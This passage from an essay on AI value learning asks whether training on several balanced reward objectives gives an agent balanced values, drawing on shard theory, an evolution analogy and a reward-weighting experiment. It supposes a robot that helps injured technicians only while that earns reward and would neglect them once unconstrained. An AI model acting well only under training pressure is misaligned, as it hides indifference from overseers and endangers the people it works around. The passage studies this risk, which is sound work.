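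### Balanced rewards and balanced values

All these rules combine scores that a designer has defined, but a learning agent may not come to value what the designer scored. In shard theory, reward shapes an agent's values without becoming what the agent values. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favoured a single outcome, reproduction, and produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and sex. If selection for one objective can produce an agent with many, training on several balanced objectives could also produce an agent with only one.

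If injured technicians held up the experiments during training, a robot that valued only results would still help them promptly and earn the full reward, even if that reward were the lowest of its scores on the separate objectives. Its indifference to the technicians would show only in a laboratory where the experiments could run without them.

The mathematics experiments show a weaker version of this gap. Liu and colleagues gave correctness and length equal weight on equal scales, and the model still improved one at the other's expense for a while. But they measured performance, and a model can write shorter answers without valuing brevity.

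Designers can avoid part of this problem by building the aggregation function into the planner, as in ValuePlanner, instead of only into the training reward. But the function can rank only the plans it is given. If they all scored 0 for help, a function that takes the minimum score would rank them equally.
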